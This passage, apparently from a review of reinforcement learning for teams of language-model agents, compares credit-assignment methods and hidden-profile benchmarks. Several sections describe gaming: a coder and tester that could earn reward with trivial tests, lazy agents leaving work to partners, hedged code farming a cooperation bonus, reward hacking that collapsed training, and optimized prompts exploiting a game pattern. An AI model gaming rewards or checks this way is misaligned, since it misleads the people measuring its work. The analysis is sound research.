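On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the trained pair of 3-billion-parameter models passed 61.6% of the tests in a single turn. A single 7-billion-parameter model passed 64.8% untrained and 65.6% after training. On problems that Liu and colleagues chose because they divide naturally into parts, the pair scored 71.2% and the trained single model scored 66.7%. This second result is some evidence for training a team, since neither the pair nor the single model had a second turn or outside feedback.

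A second turn raised the pair's scores to 68.4% and 75.0%, but the agents had error reports from a syntax checker and test runs to work from. In another version, the feedback came from Claude Sonnet 4, a much stronger model whose prompt included the tests. When the agents revised without outside feedback, the second turn was no better than the first.

The bonus for calling the helper is a weak measure of cooperation. In one program, the main function calls the helper inside an error handler and also contains its own full solution in case the helper crashes. This code can earn both parts of the bonus even when the main agent could have solved the problem alone. Liu and colleagues found that main agents typically wrote cautious code like this.

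### A critic instead of many samples

Sampling several responses at every turn soon becomes expensive. If each history branches into K joint responses, and each of those branches again, a task with n agents and H turns needs

nK(K^H − 1) / (K − 1)

model calls. Two agents with four samples per branching point need 40 calls for two turns and 680 for four turns.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic*, replaced the branching with a critic, a network that predicts the team's eventual score from the conversation so far. In 2025 the same group had argued that central critics scale badly to language. This time they built one from a language model. The advantage of a turn is

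reward on this turn + γ × (predicted score after the turn) − (predicted score before it),

where γ discounts later rewards. If the critic predicts 0.4 before a turn and 0.7 after it, with no discount and no immediate reward, the turn gets an advantage of +0.3. The agents can therefore learn from a good intermediate step without waiting for the end of the task.

The group compared a central critic, which reads every agent's history, with separate critics that each read only one agent's history. They also trained single models about as large as the whole team. The table gives the better of two trained single models for each task. Writing scores come from the reward, programming scores are pass rates, and Minecraft scores measure how closely the finished building overlaps the target.

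| Task | Trained single model | MAGRPO team | Team, separate critics | Team, central critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 94.7 | 93.5 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| Paper introductions | 95.3 | 93.1 | 94.1 | 95.0 |
| Programming | 62.5 | 74.3 | 59.1 | 75.2 |
| Minecraft lettering | 49.8 | 50.6 | 44.6 | 68.5 |
| Minecraft house | 55.9 | 50.9 | 46.8 | 52.7 |

The first MAGRPO study found a large gain in writing quality when it compared a trained team with an untrained single model. The gain almost disappears when the single model is also trained. The team is still faster, as two small models working in parallel finished a summary in 1.8 seconds, while the trained single model took about 4 seconds.

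The single models had only one turn, while the teams had two in programming and four in Minecraft, with outside feedback between turns. The programming gap of almost 13 points therefore mixes the effect of teamwork with the effect of a second try. The group says it kept the single models to one turn because the feedback for the two settings differs too much. In the house-building task, the single model beat the team even without the extra turns.

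The central critic's advantage over the other team methods was clearest when the agents worked over four turns. In programming, it finally performed about as well as MAGRPO but converged after about 2,000 training steps instead of 5,000. Separate critics worked poorly because each used only one agent's history while the other agent kept changing.

In *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, Chen, Liu and Amato (2026) added a small network that continually estimates the hidden state of the task and what the partner will do next. During training, the program corrects these estimates using facts that the agents could not see. The method beat plain actor-critic training, especially on tasks with many turns. This comparison of training methods does not show whether a team was needed.

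### Why plain GRPO fails in a conversation

GRPO's comparison is fair only between answers to the same prompt, and a coder's prompts differ from run to run after the first turn. Suppose one run starts with a program that passes 90% of the tests, and the coder's revision lowers this to 80%. Another run starts at 10%, and the revision raises it to 50%. If the training program compares the two revisions by their scores, it reinforces the first, even though that revision made its program worse.

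The training method could compare only responses to the same prompt. But after the first turn, each group would usually contain a single response, and the model can't learn from it without another response to compare it with.

Zhao and colleagues found that training a team with plain GRPO, using an 8-billion-parameter model, lowered its score on all six programming and maths tests. On CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, the score fell from 17.6% to 10.3%. Zhang describes a different remedy for unstable training, which is to normalize the advantages separately for each agent.

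The solution in *Stronger-MAS* is AT-GRPO, short for agent- and turn-wise GRPO. For a coder and a tester it works like this:

1. Give the coder its current prompt and sample K programs, with K = 4 in the experiments.
2. Score all four and compute their advantages within this group.
3. Keep the program with the highest reward as the coder's actual move, and store all four for training.
4. Do the same with four candidate tests from the tester.
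5. Run the chosen program on the chosen test, add the result to both prompts and start the next turn.
6. After a batch of tasks, update the shared policy on all the groups, or each separate policy on its own role's groups.

Every comparison is now between responses to the same prompt. Because only one candidate continues to the next turn, two agents over four turns need 32 model calls instead of the 680 in a full tree.

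The shortcut assumes that the candidate with the best immediate score also gives the best chance of eventual success. Zhao and colleagues prove that always picking the best-scoring action is optimal under that assumption, but the assumption may not hold, since a program that passes more tests now may be harder to repair. Training also differs from later use, because the agents continue from the best of four attempts during training, while at test time each agent writes one response and has no reward to choose by.

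### Keeping the coder and tester from fooling each other

The reward for agent i on turn t is

r = α × team reward + local reward,

with α = 1. The team reward is the share of trusted tests that the program passes. The coder's local reward gives 0.1 if the program compiles, 0.1 if it runs without crashing, and up to 0.8 for the share of trusted tests passed. A working program that passes 60% of the tests therefore earns 0.6 from the team reward and 0.68 locally, or 1.28 in total.

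A simpler design would reward both agents whenever the coder's program passes the tester's tests, but they could then earn the reward without solving the problem. For a sorting task, the tester could test only an empty list, and the coder could write a program that always returns an empty list. Both would receive the full reward, and further training would reinforce this behavior. Neither agent needs to intend this, since each is only adapting to whatever the other makes easy.

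Zhao and colleagues prevent the worst of it with two checks that neither agent can influence. Trusted tests check the program, and a known-correct reference program checks the tester's tests. If the tester writes a test that expects sorting 3, 1, 2 to give 3, 2, 1, the reference program returns 1, 2, 3 and the tester loses reward.

A trivial but correct test still passes that check. An appendix adds a second measure, which plants small bugs in a program and counts how many the tests catch. This would penalize trivial tests. The printed weights for the tester add up to 1.8 instead of 1, so it is unclear how much this measure counted in training.

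The tester's four candidate tests are all paired with the same current program, so they receive the same team reward, which cancels out when AT-GRPO subtracts the group's average. Only the local reward distinguishes the candidates. As described, AT-GRPO teaches the tester to write correct tests, but it doesn't directly reward a test for leading the coder to a better program on the next turn.

The average number of turns fell during training, and Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence of closer alignment between the agents. Easier tests would also shorten the conversation, because it ends when the program and tests agree. Scores on trusted tests rose, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

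### Results with small and larger models

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. The puzzles were 4×4 Sudoku, the box-pushing game Sokoban on a 6×6 grid, and Plan-Path, which involves finding a route through a 10×10 grid with obstacles. The programming problems came from LiveCodeBench, APPS and CodeContests, and the competition maths problems came from AIME and OlympiadBench. The tables give the percentage of problems solved.

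**1.7 billion parameters**

| Test | Single | Single + GRPO | Untrained team | Team + GRPO | AT-GRPO, shared policy | AT-GRPO, separate policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 7.0 | 29.0 | 69.0 | 87.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Sokoban | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 11.5 |
| Plan-Path | 5.0 | 11.0 | 10.0 | 82.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 11.6 | 18.8 | 19.0 | 20.6 | 20.9 | 24.0 |
| APPS | 16.2 | 17.0 | 16.6 | 17.6 | 17.6 | 18.6 |
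| CodeContests | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 7.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.4 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 13.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.8 | 6.7 | 13.0 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 18.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 22.2 | 23.8 | 35.9 | 35.0 | 39.6 | 35.2 |

**8 billion parameters**

| Test | Single | Single + GRPO | Untrained team | Team + GRPO | AT-GRPO, shared policy | AT-GRPO, separate policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 48.0 | 54.0 | 72.0 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.0 |
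| Sokoban | 9.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 | 30.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Plan-Path | 12.0 | 47.0 | 71.0 | 96.0 | 93.0 | 96.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 22.8 | 25.7 | 28.0 | 24.2 | 30.3 | 33.1 |
| APPS | 30.2 | 37.0 | 44.4 | 40.2 | 45.8 | 46.5 |
| CodeContests | 15.8 | 12.1 | 17.6 | 10.3 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 36.6 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 20.0 | 26.7 | 30.0 | 26.7 | 35.2 | 40.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 55.0 | 54.8 | 56.5 | 53.2 | 56.8 | 56.6 |

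AT-GRPO with separate policies beat the trained single agent on every test at both model sizes, but many of its gains in programming and maths are small compared with the untrained team. At 8 billion parameters, training added 2.1 points on APPS, 0.5 on CodeContests and 0.1 on OlympiadBench. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a difference of three or four points there is about one problem.

At the smaller model size, separate policies did better on all three programming tests, where the coder and tester have quite different jobs. A shared policy did better on OlympiadBench. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the maths roles overlap enough for one to learn from the other's experience.

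The extra training wasn't free. In programming, one training round took about ten minutes for the team and five for the single agent.

### The planning result and the missing tools

*Stronger-MAS* reports as its headline result that planning accuracy rose from 14–47% with a trained single agent to 96–99.5% with a trained team, both using the 8-billion-parameter model. The 99.5% is the team's Sudoku score, but the 14–47% range omits the single agent's Sudoku score of 54%. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the best team solved only 11.5% of the Sokoban puzzles.

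The bigger problem is that the planning team could use Python and the single agent may not have been able to. In the team, a tool agent writes a Python program and the environment runs it. A second agent then reads the code and its output and decides on the final moves. Zhao and colleagues describe the single agent only as an executor that performs actions. They say the two settings had the same observations and rewards and differed only in whether several agents could discuss the task. But the appendices include prompts for the team's tool agent and planner and none for a single planning agent, and nothing in them indicates that the single agent could run Python.

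That matters a lot on a 10×10 grid. Breadth-first search, a standard algorithm, always finds the shortest route by exploring all squares one step away, then all squares two steps away, and so on. An agent that can write and run it has almost solved Plan-Path, which is much harder for an agent that must work out the route in text. Even before training, the 8-billion-parameter team scored 71%, compared with 47% for the trained single agent.

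Zhao and colleagues' comparison with MAPoRL has the same issue. On GSM8K with Phi-3-mini, they report 81.0% for MAPoRL's trained debaters and 84.4% for their own untrained team, which pairs a reasoning agent with one that uses tools. They attribute the gain to the difference in roles, but being able to run calculations would explain a gain on arithmetic problems at least as well.

Tools don't account for all of the improvement, because the untrained teams had them too. Training took the smaller team from 10% to 97% on Plan-Path, and the larger team from 16% to 98% on Sokoban. In one Sokoban example, the tool agent correctly calculates a path for the box. Before training, the planner follows that path itself and walks into a wall. After training, it moves behind the box and then pushes it along the path. The planner has learned to use its partner's message, though a lone agent would have had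 to learn the same thing to use the output of its own program.

Zhao and colleagues trained a code-writing agent alone on Plan-Path at the smaller size, and it reached only 14.5%. This is a partial control at best, since they don't describe its prompt or say whether it could check its program's output and try again. The decisive comparison would be a single agent with a Python interpreter, four turns and the same training.

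The rewards for the planning tasks included hints, such as whether a move lay on a shortest path. To check how much these hints mattered, Zhao and colleagues repeated the training with rewards only for success and correct formatting, and they report the results in the appendices. Scores fell from 93% to 89% on Plan-Path and from 96% to 93% on Sokoban, and stayed at 99.5% on Sudoku, so the hints explain little of the result.

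They also let a single agent revise its answers in programming and maths, which usually made the answers worse. On LiveCodeBench, the trained 8-billion-parameter agent scored 25.7% in one turn and 16.8% with revisions. More turns alone evidently don't help these models, but the lone agent had to revise without new information, whereas the team's coder saw the results of running its program on the tests.

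### Reading a before-and-after score

Comparing the same team before and after training avoids the problem of unequal tools. The roles, the interpreter and the limit on turns stay the same, so a large gain on new problems is good evidence that training improved the system, but it doesn't show which part improved. The Plan-Path team's 87-point gain could have come from the tool agent learning to write a correct search program, the planner learning to use the output, or both.

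Some of the improvement may come from the tester learning to follow the required format, which alone would raise a team's score. In the case studies, the untrained tester sometimes left out the expected output or labelled it in a format that the checker rejected, while the trained tester followed the format.

One possible correction is to subtract the gain a single agent gets from training. On Plan-Path at 8 billion parameters, the team with separate policies gained 25 points and the single agent gained 35, so by this measure training helped the single agent more. But the team started at 71% and had only 29 points left to gain. On Sokoban, the team gained 82 points and the single agent gained 5, but the missing tools may have held the single agent back.

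Park and colleagues' solo test checks more directly whether the collaboration is real, and it is easy to run. If a coder trained in a team writes equally good programs without the tester, the coder itself has improved. If its solo score hasn't changed since before training, the gain depends on something it reads during the conversation. The debaters' conversation included the verifier's scores as well as their partners' arguments.

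## Training that scores each agent's own contribution

Zhang, Li and colleagues found in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) that training a team on one shared score can produce a lazy agent that leaves the work to its partner. They studied ReMA, a 2025 system in which two agents take turns on a maths problem. A planner, which the paper calls the meta-thinking agent, decides what to do next, and a reasoner carries out the steps. Both agents run on the same weights with different prompts, and every turn gets the same credit, based on the final answer.

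### A reasoner that leaves blanks

One problem is to count the ways to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. The word has seven letters, including two Es and two Ls, so the answer is 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260. In the trained ReMA team, the planner overlooked the second E and calculated 2,520 by itself. The reasoner sent a blank reply, the planner ended the discussion, and the reasoner gave 2,520 as the final answer. In a team trained with Zhang and colleagues' own method, the planner asked which letters repeat, and the reasoner found both pairs and got 1,260.

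Zhang and colleagues measure how much each agent contributes by hiding one step from the model and seeing how much its probabilities for the next step change. A language model draws information from earlier tokens through attention, so the researchers hide a step by blocking all attention to its tokens. They define the step's influence as the size of the resulting change, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the probabilities stay the same.

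Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During ReMA training, the reasoner's influence rose briefly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. The scores on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, changed much less:

| Team | MATH500 |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.0 |
| Trained with ReMA | 74.4 |
| Trained with ReMA, with a prompt against blank and trivial replies | 75.6 |
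| Trained with Zhang and colleagues' method | 78.4 |

The score fell by only three problems after ReMA training, so the change in influence is much stronger evidence of laziness than the drop in score. A shared reward also doesn't always lower the score. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* used a shared-reward version of ReMA on four other base models or setups, and MATH500 scores rose in all four, by 1.0 to 31.6 points.

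### Why short exchanges get more weight

ReMA's training formula divides each conversation's learning signal by its number of turns. Suppose two conversations branch from the same point, one taking two turns and the other six, and both reach the right answer with an advantage of +1. Each turn has a weight of 1/2 in the short conversation and 1/6 in the long one. The update therefore pushes the reasoner three times as hard toward the reply that led to the short conversation as toward the one that led to the long conversation.

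Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that the shorter conversation gets the larger update at a given turn unless the longer one's update, before division by length, is larger by at least the ratio of their lengths, which is three here. They also found that, over the first 20 training steps, conversations with blank or copied replies had fewer turns on average than the rest. Successful conversations with such replies therefore got extra weight early in training, when the agents' habits were forming.

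This argument holds only for successful conversations. If both conversations fail and each has an advantage of −1, each turn of the short one gets −1/2 and each turn of the long one gets −1/6, so the short one gets the heavier penalty per turn. Zhang and colleagues write that the short one gets the lighter penalty, which contradicts their theorem. How strongly the division favours short exchanges overall therefore depends on how often they succeed.

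### Three repairs

Zhang and colleagues call their method Dr. MAMR, for "Multi-Agent Meta-Reasoning Done Right". Their first change is to stop dividing by the number of turns, so that a turn has the same weight in a long conversation as in a short one.

The second is a reward for influence. The training program deletes a step from the history and checks how probable the actual next step would have been without it. If the next step had a probability of 0.4 with the full history and 0.1 without the deleted step, the influence is ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ 1.39. The paper's formula subtracts the log probabilities in the opposite order, which is probably a misprint, since it would give −1.39 and reward steps that make the next one less likely. A score based on a single continuation is unreliable, so the program averages the influence of all steps in the sampled conversations that express nearly the same idea.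 Zhang and colleagues call the result "Shapley-inspired", but it doesn't compare different combinations of agents, as a true Shapley value does.

Longer conversations may leave the reasoner stuck on an early mistake. The third repair lets it write a restart marker, drop its earlier replies and begin again from the planner's instructions. To score a restart, the program hides those earlier replies and checks whether the final answer becomes more or less probable.

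| Final answer | More probable without the earlier replies | Less probable without them |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −1 | +1 |

A step's advantage is the usual outcome advantage plus 0.1 times its influence and 0.1 times its restart reward, after all three are put on a common scale. The base model rarely restarted by itself, so Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned it on conversations in which GPT-4o had inserted faulty steps followed by a restart.

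Their published example of a restart is unconvincing. The reasoner had already found the four correct corners of a quadrilateral, and after the restart it wrote down the same four. The average scores on seven maths tests make a better case for the method as a whole:

| Model size | Single agent + GRPO | Untrained team | ReMA | Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 30.6 | 42.6 | 48.1 |
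| 7 billion | 55.1 | 50.2 | 52.0 | 58.4 |
| 14 billion | 58.1 | 55.4 | 57.2 | 62.5 |

ReMA improved on the untrained team at every size but scored below a trained single agent. Dr. MAMR beat the single agent by two to four points. However, the single agent had neither the extra turns nor the fine-tuning on restarts, so this lead could come from more computation or more training data.

Removing the repairs one at a time is a fairer way to judge them. On four of the tests, the full 7-billion-parameter version averaged 50.0, compared with 47.2 without restarts, 45.0 with the division put back, and 43.6 without the influence reward. Two of the four tests have only 30 and 40 problems, but removing the influence reward also lowered the score on the larger OlympiadBench by seven points.

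### Influence is not usefulness

The planner's wrong answer to the ELLIPSE problem had a lot of influence because the reasoner copied it. Influence measures how much the next step depends on a message, so a misleading message can score as high as a helpful one.

An agent rewarded for influence might also learn to send messages that change other agents' replies without helping to solve the problem. For example, if the planner tells the reasoner to start its reply with an unusual word, deleting that instruction makes the reply far less probable, so the instruction would earn a high influence score.

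Dr. MAMR's main safeguard is the small weight it gives to influence. In a failed conversation with an outcome advantage of −1, a step whose influence is two standard deviations above average still scores −0.8. But when the sampled conversations for a problem all succeed or all fail, the outcome advantage is zero, and only the influence and restart rewards determine the update. Zhang and colleagues don't report a test of whether agents exploit this. They show that both agents' influence rises under Dr. MAMR, but this is weak evidence of better collaboration because training rewards almost the same quantity.

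They also tried scoring the quality of each turn with a process reward model, which rates individual reasoning steps. Training collapsed after about 30 steps, which they attribute to reward hacking. The printed formula suggests another possible cause, because it adds the rating to the probability ratio in GRPO's clipping rule instead of to the advantage, where it would naturally go. A large enough rating then cancels the updates toward good answers and leaves only the updates away from bad ones. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about process rewards in general.

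### Counterfactual and Shapley credit

Counterfactual credit measures an agent's effect on the final result. It is the team's result with the agent minus the result without it.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, also considers smaller teams. It averages the difference an agent makes over every order in which the agents could join. Write v for the result that a given set of agents achieves, with v = 0 for no agents. In a team of two, agent A either joins first or joins B, so its Shapley credit is

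½ × v(A) + ½ × [v(A and B) − v(B)].

The table compares the two kinds of credit for four imaginary teams, with success rates in percent.

| Team | A alone | B alone | Together | Counterfactual credit: A, B | Shapley credit: A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better together | 50 | 30 | 90 | 60, 40 | 55, 35 |
| Same skill twice | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0, 0 | 30, 30 |
| Useless apart | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80, 80 | 40, 40 |
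| B misleads A | 80 | 0 | 70 | 70, −10 | 75, −5 |

In the first team, A's counterfactual credit is 90 − 30 = 60. Its Shapley credit is half of 50 plus half of 60, or 55. Shapley credits always add up to the team's result, here 90, while the counterfactual credits add up to 100. The second team shows the main weakness of counterfactual credit. Either agent could leave without any loss, so neither gets counterfactual credit, even though the team would achieve nothing if both left.

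Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose training language-model teams with Shapley credit in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, but they report no experiments. In response to the concern that agents would compete for credit, they argue that sabotage shrinks the total to be divided and that duplicating a partner's work earns almost nothing. The point about duplication holds for an agent that can only copy. An agent B that repeats A's answer gets no Shapley credit if it can do nothing alone, but it gets half if it could have found the answer independently, as in the second row.

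Individual credit can also make it worthwhile for an agent to help its partner. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) describes a game in which an agent can give up some reward to uncover a danger that threatens only its partner. In one version, helping adds 1.0 to the team's reward. If the fee for helping is 0.20, the helper loses 0.55 in total, because it also gives up 0.35 that it could have earned on its own task. Helping is clearly worth it for the team, but an agent that receives half of the team's gain gets only 0.50, so it does better by not helping. Counterfactual credit would give it the full 1.0.

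Malenfant varied the fee and the agent's share, and told five models the payoffs without training them on the game. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra started helping close to the predicted break-even share. Fable 5 understood the payoffs perfectly, but still helped in 97.9% of the cases where helping left it worse off. So poor incentives can make models lazy, but some models help anyway.

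Exact credit is hard to compute because a full Shapley calculation needs the result for every subset of the team, which means four subsets for two agents and 1,024 for ten. Yang and colleagues suggest sampling some of the orders in which agents could join the team. Assigning credit to single messages also takes a lot of computation. In the 2026 survey of orchestration traces, Zhang found only one system, C3, that estimates what would have happened without a particular message. The computation C3 needs grows with the number of messages and the length of the record.

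### CCPO: letting the Solver work alone

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization* (CCPO) uses a team in which removing an agent is easy. A Thinker writes out some reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the final answer. To estimate the result without the Thinker, the training program simply has the Solver answer the question alone. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the Thinker's credit is:

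- 1 if the team is right and the Solver alone is wrong;
- 0 if both are right or both are wrong;
- −1 if the team is wrong and the Solver alone is right.

The same method can't give credit to the Solver, because without a Solver there is no answer. Instead, the Solver's reward mixes the team's result with the Solver's solo result, and gives more weight to the team's result when the Thinker has recently been helpful.

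The paper proves that subtracting the solo result leaves the Thinker's average update unchanged, so it does not bias training. But the Thinker therefore learns, on average, what it would have learned from the shared reward. The solo attempt happens without the Thinker's message, so subtracting its result lowers the scores of helpful and useless messages by the same average amount.

The paper shows when subtracting the solo result can make training less noisy than using the raw shared reward, but GRPO already subtracts the group's average from that reward. If the team is right 80% of the time on a problem and the Solver alone 50%, subtracting independent solo results raises the variance of the Thinker's score from 0.16 to 0.41. The program later rescales the credits, which changes these numbers, but the solo results still add noise.

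| Base model, MATH500 | Untrained team | Shared reward | CCPO | CCPO, Thinker removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 54.0 | 60.0 | 61.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.2 | 51.8 | 53.4 | 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 74.4 | 75.4 | 77.6 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 46.4 | 78.0 | 79.4 | not reported |

CCPO beat the shared reward on MATH500 with all four models, by 1.0 to 2.2 points. Across all the maths tests, it scored higher in 13 of 18 comparisons. On AMC23, it scored 15 points higher than the shared reward with the smallest model but 12.5 points lower with the 7-billion-parameter model. With a different training algorithm, GSPO, it scored higher in four of ten comparisons, tied in three and scored lower in three. These results come from single runs, and CCPO also used more computing because of the solo attempts.

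The last column directly tests whether the trained Solver uses the Thinker's message. Removing the message lowered the score by 1.4 to 4.6 points, so the Solver does benefit from it. But the message added only 1.6 points for the 7-billion-parameter Solver, which scored 76.0 alone, already above the 75.4 of the whole team trained on a shared reward.

### SHARP: hiding one worker's report

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies the idea to larger teams, in which a planner sends subtasks to workers that can browse the web or run Python. To calculate a worker's credit, its method, SHARP, masks that worker's report, has the planner answer without it, and subtracts the new result from the original. The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero. Each agent's reward is 0.9 times the team's result plus 0.9 times its credit, plus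 a small bonus for valid tool calls.

In one example, the question was what share of the world's Jews were Ashkenazi in 1931. The planner correctly answered 92% with the worker's report but guessed 85% without it, so the worker earned full credit.

The paper calls this an approximation of the Shapley value, but the calculation only removes one worker at a time from the full team. As with counterfactual credit, two workers who report the same useful fact may therefore both get no credit.

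The closest comparison is with MATPO, which also trains a planner and workers but scores every agent by the team's result. All three systems in the table use Qwen3-8B, and the scores are in percent.

| Method | MuSiQue | GAIA-text | WebWalkerQA | FRAMES | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent + GRPO | 45.93 | 27.97 | 7.47 | 30.20 | 27.89 |
| MATPO | 47.00 | 31.65 | 7.47 | 37.10 | 30.81 |
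| SHARP | 50.76 | 33.70 | 8.50 | 37.29 | 32.56 |

The paper's headline figures are relative gains of 23.66% over single-agent methods and 14.05% over multi-agent ones. Each compares SHARP with the average of several baselines, including some without any training. SHARP's lead over MATPO is 1.75 points. The lead was largest on MuSiQue, a 200-question test in which each question requires several facts. Giving credit only to the planner raised the MuSiQue score from 47.00% to 47.60%, giving it only to the workers raised the score to 48.00%, and giving it to both raised the score to 50.76%.

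SHARP changed the workers' contributions only slightly. The share of workers with positive credit rose from 11.03% to 12.96%, and the share with negative credit fell from 5.48% to 4.40%. For the other 83%, hiding the worker's report did not change whether the final answer was right. The extra runs nearly doubled the training time per batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained team used fewer tokens per question, about 8,300 instead of 9,100.

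Counterfactual credit also depends on the answer key. In the paper's example of a harmful worker, the question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker reported that Thomas Jefferson was governor and that formal parties didn't exist yet, and the planner answered accordingly. Without the report, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican". Since the paper labels the worker harmful, that anachronistic answer must have matched the key, so the worker lost reward for an accurate report.

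### When every subset is easy to score

Calculating exact Shapley credit takes little compute on some tasks. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026), agents search software documentation for pairs of passages that contradict each other. The team's answer is the combined list of all pairs its members report, so a program can work out the answer for any subset of agents from their existing reports, without running the models again.

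Under this scheme, agents that report the same real contradiction share the credit, and a false report lowers only the credit of the agent that made it. Each agent also passes half of any positive credit to the agents whose messages it cited. He and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with different rewards and tested teams of four. Recall is the share of planted contradictions that the team found, precision is the share of its reports that were right, and F1 combines the two.

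| Reward | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 6.2% | 33.3% | 10.5% |
| Own success | 5.5% | 12.2% | 7.7% |
| Team score | 8.3% | 15.3% | 10.9% |
| Shapley credit | 9.2% | 58.4% | 15.9% |

Training on the team score made the agents report more pairs, most of them false. With Shapley credit, they became much more careful and found slightly more real contradictions. In teams of eight, Shapley credit again led to a higher F1 than the team score (20.1% against 15.8%), but the untrained team already had 19.5%. These results are good evidence that the choice of reward matters, but weaker evidence of collaboration, because an agent can improve the combined list just by judging its own findings better.

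### Rewarding contribution without rewarding talk

Malenfant's game also shows how a team can succeed without the exchange its designer intended. An optimizer called GEPA rewrote the agents' prompts to raise the game score. With Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of decisions in which an agent paid to uncover the danger fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The new prompts exploited a pattern in the game, where the option with the highest visible value was always the dangerous one. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed the pattern and to zero when he reversed it.

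Malenfant's CREDIT replays each situation with and without an agent's check and rewards the difference in the result, minus a penalty for checking. Rewarding agents just for uncovering dangers would encourage pointless checks. CREDIT creates the situations in pairs that look identical but hide different dangers, so no visible pattern can identify the danger in both. It changes prompts and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

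With CREDIT, all five models that Malenfant tested kept checking for dangers when the pattern changed. Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 completed the whole sequence of checking, warning and choosing safely almost every time. The three smaller open-weight models often failed at the last step, when the agent that received the warning had to act on it.

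## Experiments that divide information or work between agents

When every agent can read the whole question, as in most training experiments so far, a higher team score may come from extra attempts, better tools or a more skilful coder. Researchers can rule out several of these explanations by giving each agent only part of the facts. If they divide the facts well, no agent can work out the answer alone, however long it thinks, so a team that reliably succeeds must have passed information between its members. The theorem that conversation adds no information to a shared input doesn't apply, because the agents' inputs differ.

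### The hidden profile

Social psychologists have used this kind of test since 1985, when Stasser and Titus introduced the hidden profile. Everyone in a group gets a shared set of facts, which favours a wrong option. Each member also gets facts that nobody else has, and the group can identify the right option only by pooling these private facts. Members don't know which of their facts are private.

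Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example in which four village leaders must decide where to evacuate. They all know that West City, across a bridge, has well-stocked hotels, and that East Town, through a tunnel, offers shelter and volunteers. They also know that North Hill has only a school without much privacy, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to it. North Hill looks like the worst choice. Each leader also has one private fact:

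| Leader | Private fact |
|---|---|
| 1 | The river is just below the bridge |
| 2 | A dam upstream is about to release water |
| 3 | The supply truck was heading to the tunnel |
| 4 | A massive fire is blocking the supply truck |

The first two facts mean that the bridge will flood, which rules out West City. The last two show that the fire is at the tunnel, which rules out East Town. That leaves North Hill, which the villagers can still reach by the driveway. Any three of the four facts rule out only one of the two wrong options, so the group needs all four.

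People find it hard to pool information that is divided among them. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, summarize decades of experiments in which groups mostly discussed what everyone already knew, and so reinforced their first impressions. Li and colleagues gave three tasks of this kind to 24 groups of four people and to teams of GPT-4.1 agents. The human groups had a 15-minute chat and a small payment for right answers.

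| Share choosing the right option | Before talking | After talking | With all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Talking closed 54% of the gap for people and 31% for the agents.

### HiddenBench

Li and colleagues then built HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks. They wrote three themselves, adapted five from studies of people, and kept 57 of 200 that GPT-4.1 generated. They kept a generated task only if, before any discussion, GPT-4.1 agents got it right at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when given only their own share.

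Giving a single agent all the facts is the essential control, because an agent that still fails has a problem with reasoning, not communication. Across 15 models, single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. When the facts were divided between agents, the agents were right only 30.1% of the time after a discussion.

The effect of discussion varied widely between models. It raised Gemini-2.5-Pro's score from 21.7% to 67.1%, which is good evidence that the agents exchanged information, since isolated agents could not have obtained the missing facts by thinking longer. GPT-5-Nano's score changed by less than half a point. Even Gemini-2.5-Pro's team scored 31 points below the same model given all the facts.

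To find out whether the agents failed to share facts or failed to combine them, Li and colleagues changed the discussion in several ways on 18 of the tasks:

| Discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarizes each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Short structured exchange | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each agent's first message includes everything it knows | 92.6% | 98.2% |

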